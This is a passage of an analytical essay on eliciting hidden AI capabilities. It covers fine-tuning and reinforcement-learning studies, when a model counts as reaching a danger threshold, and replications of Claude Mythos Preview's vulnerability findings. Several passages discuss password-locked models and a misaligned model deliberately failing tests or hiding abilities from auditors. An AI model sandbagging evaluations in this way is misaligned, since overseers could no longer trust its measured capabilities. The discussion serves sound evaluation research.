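With 1,000 labels, the low learning rate gives a total of 450 bits, while the model that had to learn the facts has only 90, so a tester comparing totals would draw the wrong conclusion. But as labels are added, the sum per label falls steadily in both latent cases, whereas it first rises when the model has to learn the facts. With only 20 labels, that model has seen few of the facts, so even after training it does badly on new questions and there is little improvement to count.

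Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. They report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the most convincing experiment, they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, and then fine-tuned it on the task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the model needed 10 to 100 times less information. The researchers knew what the model could do because they had taught it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues could likewise check elicitation methods because they had built the models with hidden abilities.

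The two approaches are also compatible. Training only a small set of parameters eventually gives worse results than full fine-tuning because the parameters can't hold enough information. Donoway and colleagues report that this happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the ability was latent, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when the model had to learn it.

A tester still has to choose the data carefully. Learning to begin with "The answer is" lowers the loss quickly and can hide slower progress on a skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Rare skills are a more serious problem for safety tests. A rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. If the test questions are too general, a model could learn something dangerous and the sum would barely change.

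### Abilities that prompts miss during training

The ability to do something and the ability to do it on request can also develop at different times. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) observed this in small image-generating models in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, but never on small blue ones. At many points during training, they tested whether a model could produce a small blue circle, which required combining size and colour in a new way.

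With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles with nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others never learned to. Park and colleagues then tested the same models in two other ways. They either strengthened the colour in the input beyond its normal value or directly changed the model's internal activity in the direction that corresponded to "blue". Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. The models that later succeeded with ordinary prompts could therefore produce small blue circles for about 2,000 steps before those prompts worked.

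Neither method worked earlier in training, and both began to work at about the same point. This suggests that the model had changed, and that the researchers had not simply added the blue themselves. In another test, Park and colleagues took the part of the fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The later training seems mostly to have connected the prompt to an ability that was already there.

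Sometimes a model never learned to connect ordinary prompts to an ability it had. When Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, it could not produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt even after 2 million training steps, but it could after roughly 500,000 steps if they changed its internal activity. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have missed the ability throughout training.

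These were simple images with two or three properties, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to other generative models. Some related evidence comes from language models. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a small Qwen model before and after further training. They translated the difference into a direction that fitted a larger Qwen model, which had only been pre-trained, and added it to that model's activity as it ran. Without any change to its weights, the larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the version with full further training.

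The researchers used the same direction for every question, so it can't have contained the solutions. The larger model did have some help, because the direction came from a model that had been through the training and the researchers tuned the strength of the change on separate questions. Still, most of the mathematical skill must have come from the larger model's own weights.

Light fine-tuning may sometimes do little more than this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a small amount of fine-tuning had unexpectedly broad effects. In many of them, the training essentially added one constant direction to the model's activations, which pushed the model towards a general concept.

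### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Much of the progress in reasoning models has come from a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. No one has to show the model how to solve the problem, so any method it learns must come from its own attempts.

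This makes it hard to see how the model could learn to solve a problem that it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain the difficulty using a common version of the training. It gives a correct solution a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, then compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight fail, the average and every difference are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

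In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training goes beyond what the original model, or base model, could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Its expected value is the earlier formula for repeated samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over all the problems.

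An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many:

| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training steadily raised the score for one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

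On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. For two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as its own more typical ones. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

They got a different result with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, stayed ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities, at least when they come from a stronger model.

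### How pass@k can flatter a base model

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without knowing how to solve the problem. Yue and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case. They found the same general pattern in programming, where a program must pass a series of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Guessing probably doesn't explain the main result, though the check on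 AIME covers very few problems.

A more basic problem is that pass@k doesn't measure reliability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts gets the same credit as one that always solves it. On the conditional analysis, the base model may lack the ability and have only a small chance of success, which is useful to someone who can check the answers.

Pass@k can also understate what a model learned in training. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training for too long on problems that a model can already solve makes its answers less varied. This lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned something new. In the invented test above, if the model had also learned to solve a third problem, its failure to solve problem B after training would have hidden that gain.

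The study therefore followed only the problems that the base model had failed to solve. Some of them became solvable during training. This alone is not conclusive, because a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and might be solved in the next 256 without any training. But the study also trained models only on problems with no success in eight attempts. These models' pass@256 rose above the base model's on two sets of hard problems, while training on easier problems could lower pass@256.

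### Evidence that training can add abilities

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and left open whether much more training would change the result. Others have since reported that it can. The best-known study, *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer than usual and found improvements even on tasks where the base model had failed every attempt.

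Cai and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could solve, then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. With reinforcement learning alone, it fell by 0.5 points.

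The limit that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore not fixed, but what moved it is less clear. The model may have learned new methods from the stronger model's solutions, as in distillation. Or it may have already known the methods, learned how to use them from a few dozen examples, and then become reliable at them through reinforcement learning. Pass@k can't distinguish between these explanations.

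*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but the model now solves the problem about one time in six instead of almost never.

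To test this, they invented puzzles based on four sets of rules. In one set, the model combines three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ and BBC make BDB. The researchers trained models only on one-step problems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Before training, a model failed many of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%.

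The training had never included a longer problem, so it can't have taught the solutions directly. The models' success rate on a longer problem also closely followed the product of their success rates on its steps. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a new capability by improving old ones. However, the training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single steps they had previously done well.

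Part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is about how many failed attempts show that a model lacks a capability. Wang, Li and colleagues say that a model lacks it if all of 128 attempts fail. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who sometimes allowed that many attempts, would probably say that the base model could already solve it.

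Reporting the changes separately is more useful than arguing over one total. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between keeping rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. It recommends that researchers also report the problems that the base model could solve but the trained model could not. This would show when a model had gained one ability and lost another, which an average can hide.

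All these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show how often training at leading companies adds abilities. But they suggest a useful check for long, dangerous tasks. Even if a model never completes the whole task, a tester can start it at each step in turn and measure how often it gets that step right. A model that succeeds 30% of the time at each of five steps would almost always fail the full test, but it might start passing after moderate further training on the separate steps.

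## Whether a level is reached when the ability exists or when it is shown

In the invented timeline, a company releases a model in January. The model fails an institute's hacking test in March, and the same weights pass it in October with a better scaffold. Suppose the institute had written in its March report, "This model has not reached the level of concern." By December everyone accepts both results, but they can still disagree about whether that sentence was true when the institute published it, because "reached" can mean at least four things.

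| A model reaches a level when... | Date in the timeline | Was the March sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| its weights support the ability | November, when the company finished the weights | No |
| someone first shows the ability | October | Yes |
| a person or group relevant to the threat could afford to bring the ability out | Depends on who that is and what the new scaffold would have cost them | Depends on the same things |
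| never, because only whole systems reach levels | October, for the model with the new scaffold | Yes, of the system the institute tested |

### When the weights support the ability

The argument for November has three premises:

1. A capability is something a model would do reliably under stated conditions, and this can be true before anyone creates those conditions. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it.
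2. The October scaffold is among the conditions that count, because it contained no hints about the 20 tasks.
3. The weights did not change between November and October.

If all three are true, the model would have passed in March with the October scaffold, so it had already reached the level.

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. A tester without the password sees only the bad performance. These models make it hard to deny that an ability can exist without being shown, since it would be strange to say that typing the password creates the ability and deleting the password removes it.

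If a level is reached as soon as the ability exists, nobody could ever establish that a model has *not* reached it. Bowman's point that failed prompts can't rule out an ability applies to failed scaffolds too. Testers could only ever show that a model has crossed the threshold, so the threshold seems of little use to a company deciding whether to release the model.

I think whether a model has reached a level doesn't depend on anyone's ability to prove it. A doctor can't prove that a patient has no cancer cells, but the patient may still have none. Testers can also make "not reached" more probable by trying very different scaffolds. A company still needs a separate rule for how much evidence is enough.

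The second premise is easier to challenge. Enough further training can teach a model almost anything, so someone has to draw a line between bringing out an ability and teaching it. One natural way to draw it is by how much effort it takes to get the model to show the ability.

### When someone first shows it

The argument for counting a level as reached only when the ability is shown is that a threshold exists to trigger the safeguards a company has promised, and people can act only on what they can find out. Outsiders can check a recorded test, but not whether a company has kept a promise that depends on an undiscovered property of a network. Requiring a demonstration also keeps enthusiasts from crediting any model with any latent ability they like.

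If a level counts as reached only when the ability is shown, the danger a model is judged to pose depends on who has tested it. Two companies could hold copies of the same weights. If one tested them thoroughly and found the ability, while the other tested them only with a simple scaffold and missed it, the weights would have reached the level at the first company but not at the second. A company could also postpone the date on which the level is reached by testing less.

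It is also unclear whose demonstration counts. Suppose a criminal privately got the model to pass in June. If that counts, the model reached the level on a date the public could not have known, and the answer loses its main advantage. If it doesn't, the criminal could have been using the model to break into networks for four months before the model officially reached the level.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats dangerous-capability tests as estimates of a lower bound on what AI systems can do. This makes sense only if a system's true capability can be higher than the estimate, which means that a system can reach a level before anyone shows that it has.

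Defenders of the October date can say that it marks when a duty begins rather than when a danger begins. In the same way, a thief's sentence runs from the verdict, months after the theft. A rule can also require a minimum amount of testing, so that companies can't avoid the duty by not testing. This is a sensible way to write a rule, but the comparison supports the view that the level was reached before October, because the court also finds that the theft happened before the verdict.

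### When someone could afford to bring it out

A third view is that a model reaches a level when someone who might do harm could draw out the ability with the resources they have. A lone criminal can't use an ability that would take a billion dollars to bring out, but one that would take a weekend is dangerous even if nobody has brought it out yet.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that testers should look for the performance someone could probably get with as much prompting, fine-tuning or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's capability as the targets it can reach within given budgets of work and limits on input. It also distinguishes what is stored in the system from assistance, which it defines as a change to the task input that reduces the work needed.

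Suppose the October scaffold cost $30,000 to develop, including the failed attempts. A criminal group with $100,000 and the necessary skills could have developed it as soon as the company released the model, so for that group the model reached the level in January. A lone hacker with $500 had to wait until somebody published the scaffold.

The cost of getting a result from a model should include the failed attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used that model to search for unknown security flaws. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The researchers point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The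 $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so it wasn't the cost of finding that one flaw alone.

One objection is that the date moves as costs fall. People publish scaffolds and computation gets cheaper, so a model can cross a threshold without any change to its weights. *Code-Augur* (2026) shows how low the cost of a repeat can be. Its scaffold, running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the security library wolfSSL that Anthropic's model had reported first. The developers chose that library because they knew it had contained the flaw, so $1.39 is not what a fresh search would cost.

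I think the moving date is a strength. If picking a lock once cost thieves $1 million and now costs them $100, the lock has become less secure, although the metal hasn't changed. A later fall in price also doesn't make the March statement false, because it concerns what people could afford in March. But a company that lets anyone download the weights has to consider what bringing out the ability will cost for as long as people may use the model.

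It is harder to say whose budget to use and how much effort is enough. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that a model's performance can always be improved, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. A cautious evaluator could put in more effort than an attacker probably would, but they think this is likely too conservative and a poor use of time. They leave open how much effort is enough.

### When only whole systems reach levels

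The fourth answer starts from the fact that every score depends on the set-up as well as the weights. On this view, the March system failed, the October system passed, and both reports are true because the two teams tested different systems.

*Antaeus* (2026), a program that uses language models to look for security flaws in large codebases, offers some support for crediting part of the ability to the scaffold, since it improved results with models from two companies. It found far more of the known flaws than simpler set-ups did, with both Claude and GPT models, and its developers conclude that the gain comes from how the program organises the code for the model. It also found a given flaw more consistently, recovering it in over 85% of repeated runs on average, compared with under 60% for every ordinary agent they tried.

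However, a government can learn little from an assessment of the March system about what a thief could do with the same weights in a different scaffold. A company could also stay below a threshold by testing its model in a poor scaffold.

Supporters of the systems view can answer that an assessor should consider all the systems people might reasonably build around the weights. That is a good answer, but judging what is reasonable again depends on what people could afford. The systems view correctly describes what a test measured, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should cover unless a company controls the whole product.

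### Why the threat determines the date

Thresholds guard against different dangers, and a date that suits one can be wrong for another.

When the danger is that a person will misuse the model to do harm, the affordable-cost answer fits best, because the danger depends on what outsiders can draw out of the model with the access, money and skill they have. In the timeline, this danger starts in January, or earlier if somebody steals the weights. It spreads to people with fewer resources if the October team publishes its scaffold.

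A misaligned model is one whose behaviour serves goals its developers did not intend. The danger from such a model depends on what it could do in pursuit of those goals with the tools and permissions the company has given it, not on an attacker's budget. It could start in November, before any outsider had access.

Waiting for a demonstration is especially risky in this case, because such a model might fail a test on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a dishonest developer could train a model to hide abilities from auditors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, recommends assessing what a system tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. It also calls for methods that take fewer resources to infer suppressed abilities that are hard to bring out in a laboratory.

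Counting a level as reached once the weights contain the ability comes closer to what matters for misalignment, but it can include too many abilities. Some appear only when a person supplies a strategy, such as the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass as human. These matter for misuse, but a model acting alone might never adopt such a persona. Conversely, a model that refuses every hacking request may be useless to criminals but still able to hack when doing so serves some other goal. The same weights can therefore reach a level at different times for misuse and misalignment.

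### Potential and deployment in "Levels of AGI"

The same question comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale with five levels: "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". One of their six principles is to focus on potential rather than deployment. Under this principle, a system that could replace workers at most jobs should count as AGI even if laws or ethical concerns keep employers from using it.

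Morris and colleagues write that *demonstrating* that a system can perform the tasks should be enough, and they reject waiting until people use the system in the world. They don't say that an undemonstrated ability would count, so this principle doesn't support dating a level to the weights. In the invented timeline, it rules out only the view that the model reaches the level when somebody breaks into a network with it.

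Their example shows why "potential" needs more detail. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. Yet they thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts good enough to get its best work. The same system could therefore be at two levels, depending on who was using it. Skilled users were selling prompts on online marketplaces, and if a good prompt costs little, the higher level seems right for anyone willing to pay for one.

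Another principle is that tests should resemble real use. Morris and colleagues take the DALL-E 2 example as a reason to measure deployed rather than idealised performance, which is in tension with judging by potential. I don't think one number can measure both, because a business choosing a tool for its staff needs to know what typical users get, while someone worried about misuse needs to know what the most skilled likely attacker gets.

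*Levels of AGI* (2023) proposes an easy way to show that a system has not reached a level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But failing a task with one prompt doesn't show that the system cannot do it. Google's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), describes the 2023 scale as a first step and proposes a more detailed framework based on cognitive abilities. One reason it gives is that people often underestimate or overhype today's AI tools.

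### Backdating a level and moving the goalposts

In December the institute might announce that the model had reached the level by January after all. The company might complain that the institute had changed the standard after seeing the result. That complaint would be fair if true, but if the institute kept the same standard and learned something new about the model, it has only corrected a mistake.

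Backdating is justified when the later test used the same weights, tasks and pass mark, and any added help was fair and already available at the earlier date to whoever poses the threat. If the threat is a criminal group with $100,000, the October result supports a January date only if such a group could have built that scaffold in January. If the scaffold had depended on a newer AI model released in September, the group could not have built it in January, even though the original weights had not changed.

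Sceptics and enthusiasts can both unfairly change the standard to suit their view. A sceptic who predicted that no AI model would solve 10 of the tasks might insist in October that 15 had always been the real test. An enthusiast might credit the November weights with something the model learned from a million later training examples. Sometimes, though, changing a standard is right. If the 20 tasks turned out to be in the training data, the institute should replace them, explain why, and rerun earlier models on the new tasks so that it doesn't compare passes on the old tasks with failures on the new ones.

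In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) traces similar disputes about AGI to details that definitions leave out. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the test allows. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, for example, did not support it, and those based on economic effects were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

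The proposed remedy includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies results, whether outsiders can verify them and who may revise the threshold. A definition isn't false because it comes from a company that profits from a particular verdict, but it is less independent. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other scorers might reach different verdicts. The audit's questions are still worth asking about a safety threshold, particularly when the company that must obey it can also rewrite it.

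### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an argument began over whether older models had already reached a dangerous level. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so they could fix important software first.

AISLE, a company that finds and repairs flaws with its own AI system, soon reported that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes taking flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolating the relevant code and asking eight models about it. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD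 flaw was subtler, and only one of the eight, also a small open model, recovered the full explanation.

Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. This conclusion suits AISLE, which sells a system and doesn't train leading models. In a later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort wrote that the defensive capability was "never locked inside Mythos in the first place". The security expert Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's replication in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* when he questioned how much of an advance the new model was. But Fort also stated the experiment's main limit, that it did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaws from start to finish.

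### The isolated code and the false alarms

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part in advance. Anthropic's researchers asked their model to search a whole project, starting each run at a different file. AISLE gave its models the specific function that contained the flaw, along with some background. *From Grind to Grasp* would class this help as assistance because it changes the input and reduces the work. The help also fails the test of whether someone could have written it before seeing the question, because choosing the function required knowing where the flaw was.

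Fort responded that a well-designed scaffold would isolate pieces of code anyway. If a program gives the model every function in turn, nobody needs to know beforehand which one is flawed. But the model will then see mostly sound code, so its false-alarm rate matters a great deal.

AISLE's first test could not measure this, because a model that called every piece of code flawed would have passed. After a reader pointed out the problem, AISLE gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. If one function in 1,000 were flawed, and a model flagged that one and two-thirds of the rest, a reviewer would get 666 false alarms for one real flaw. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired code looks much like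 the flawed original.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder test. Semgrep gave five models the whole file, simply asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times. On the OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, pointed to the wrong function every time. Qwen 3.6-plus did best, making the right function its main finding and explaining part of the problem in one run. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 did the same in two of eight runs.

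The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 then gave at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD explanation in all eight runs, and all three leading commercial models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", is consistent with these results only if choosing the function for the model counts as such a hint. Semgrep also has a commercial interest here, since it sells code-scanning software and recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before passing it to a language model.

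David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a similar test at University College London with six flaws. Each model got the right file but no hints, and had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. Kimi K2, an open model that had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, found it in none. A model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 found it in one, but the paper lists the identifier for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, so this result is poor evidence about Opus 4.7. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, and David and Gervais say they have not shown that the models would fail "under any elicitation".

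### The same model in a different scaffold

Another company, Vidoc Security, soon got a very different result with Opus 4.6. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that the model found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs. Vidoc had the model choose where to divide the file into chunks, then started a separate agent on each chunk. The agents could also look at other files.

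This is close to the invented timeline. Opus 4.6 failed in all eight runs in Semgrep's set-up and succeeded in all three in Vidoc's. If the set-up made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs is 1 in 165. The chunks probably helped partly by giving the model many more places to report a flaw, and Vidoc's results table doesn't count false alarms. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs with the new scaffold, so the scaffold didn't help every model. Vidoc sells security software and, like AISLE, concludes that customers need a good system around the model.

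AISLE answered the objection about isolated code by building a simple scanner. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how the scanner gives a cheap model every file in turn, then has a model review each finding several times. The open model GPT-OSS-20B had raised a false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD function in all three earlier runs. With the scanner, it found the original flaw in two out of three runs and raised no false alarm about it in three runs on the repaired code. The model's weights were the same, so the improvement came from the scanner.

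Fort's team then scanned the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. The team examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and some were real errors that nobody had fixed. All the model calls for the project cost less than $100, not counting the people's time. Fort concedes that the scanner would miss many complex flaws, and the tests on known flaws did not include the OpenBSD one.

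The outside researcher clearbluejar repeated part of this work on about 50 FreeBSD files and reported the results in *System Over Model, Tested*. Two open models at first seemed to miss the known flaw, but one of them found it in all 17 reruns on the relevant file, so its original miss was one unlucky run in 18. False alarms were more persistent. Only one of the 30 findings that the model's first scan reported as valid was a real defect. Adding a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 findings to five. In a separate check, that stage kept the known flaw five times out of five. clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems, but has published the code and results.

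Larger models also raise false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-alarm rate of about 30% when it used Anthropic's new model and two others on its products. The rate fell as the company further trained the models on the software they were searching.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

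Much of this argument concerned only half of Anthropic's claim, which covered both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker must do both, first noticing a weakness and then building something that uses it to crash a machine or take control of it.

Anthropic had never said that older models were bad at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, but almost never succeeded in building exploits without help. In one experiment with Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When the researchers reran the experiment, the new model produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so not all of these exploits would have worked against ordinary users.

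Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the new model's skill at building exploits concerned Anthropic most. They report results on ExploitBench, a test from outside researchers with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. In the standard scaffold, the new model achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so for any. One other model did so for two flaws, but only with a scaffold that its owners keep private. Anthropic tested its own models and has an interest in how they perform, but the outside researchers checked the results and transcripts.

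AISLE's models, by contrast, only described how an exploit might work. None proposed the method Anthropic's model had used to get around a key obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but AISLE did not test them. Vidoc did not try to reproduce the FreeBSD exploit either. Fort suspects that the gap would narrow if the small models had tools, but none of these replications tested that.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that the new model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

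Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more simply because they searched more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI thinks the new model's main advantages in this area are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

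Epoch AI also cleared up confusion about which weights people had tested. Some evaluators had used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was clearly weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. People who said GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were often right about the early version.

### How the four answers apply to Mythos

If a level is reached once a model's weights support the ability, Vidoc's result justifies some backdating. Opus 4.6 existed before Anthropic announced the OpenBSD flaw, and splitting a file into chunks is acceptable help. But Vidoc chose the file because it knew the flaw was there, so the evidence supports only the claim that Opus 4.6 could already find this flaw if someone pointed it to the right file. AISLE's first experiment supports the still weaker claim that small open models could recognise the simpler flaw when given the right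 function. Neither result shows that the older models' weights supported reliable exploitation.

If a level counts as reached only once someone has demonstrated the ability, Anthropic's model was the first to reach it, both at finding these particular flaws unaided and at exploiting them regularly. This is an accurate record of events but a poor guide to what criminals could already have done with older models, because few people had published serious attempts to find out.

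The replications appear to have cost less than the same work would have cost an attacker in March. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, but scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel at that price could cost about $1 million. An attacker could spend much less by ranking the files first, as Anthropic did, or by using a cheaper model, as AISLE did, but would still have to sort through the false alarms. A well-funded group could probably have afforded to find some serious flaws before April, but there is no comparable evidence that it could have got the older models to build advanced exploits reliably.

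Fort's slogan that the system matters more than the model is an example of the fourth answer, and part of the evidence supports it. With the weights fixed, better scaffolds let the model find things it had missed and removed most of the false alarms. But on ExploitBench, where the scaffold was fixed and the model varied, the score for the most serious exploits ranged from 0 to 21. A scaffold can make up for a weaker model on some tasks but not on others, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the capability lies in the model or in the whole system.

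Anthropic restricted access mainly because of exploitation, so the replications undermine its decision less than many readers supposed. They do weaken the idea that limiting access to one model would keep attackers from finding flaws. Cheng and colleagues expected the restriction to help for only a limited time, and predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

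## What a failed test tells us about an ability

In the invented timeline, the model failed the institute's test in March, and the same weights passed in October. The March failure was some evidence that the model lacked the ability, but it did not prove it. The more likely a test is to bring out an ability the model has, the more a failure should lower people's confidence that the ability is there.

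In July 2020, soon after the first users got access to GPT-3, Gwern Branwen wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means running the model and reading what it writes. Branwen added that nearly every time GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings eventually worked, according to a comment quoting the remark in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter.

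That tally covers one enthusiast's own projects, so it can't show how often failures in general are the tester's fault. Failures on good tests can still make it very unlikely that a model has the ability.

### How much a failure should lower the estimate

Suppose that, before any test, evidence such as a model's results on easier tasks or what similar models can do suggests a 30% chance that it has some dangerous ability. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability. A test that brings the ability out 70% of the time would catch 210 of them and miss 90. The 700 models without the ability would also fail, for a total of 790 failures. Since 90 of those 790 models have the ability, a failed test lowers the chance that a model has it from 30% to about 11%.

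A test that detects the ability 95% of the time misses only 15 of the 300 that have it. Of the 715 that then fail the test, about 2% have the ability.

If p is the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d is the test's detection rate (the chance that it finds an ability that is there), then the chance after a failed test is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The table also gives results for p = 80%.

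| Detection rate | Chance after a failure, starting from 30% | Chance after a failure, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 70% | 11% | 55% |
| 95% | 2% | 17% |
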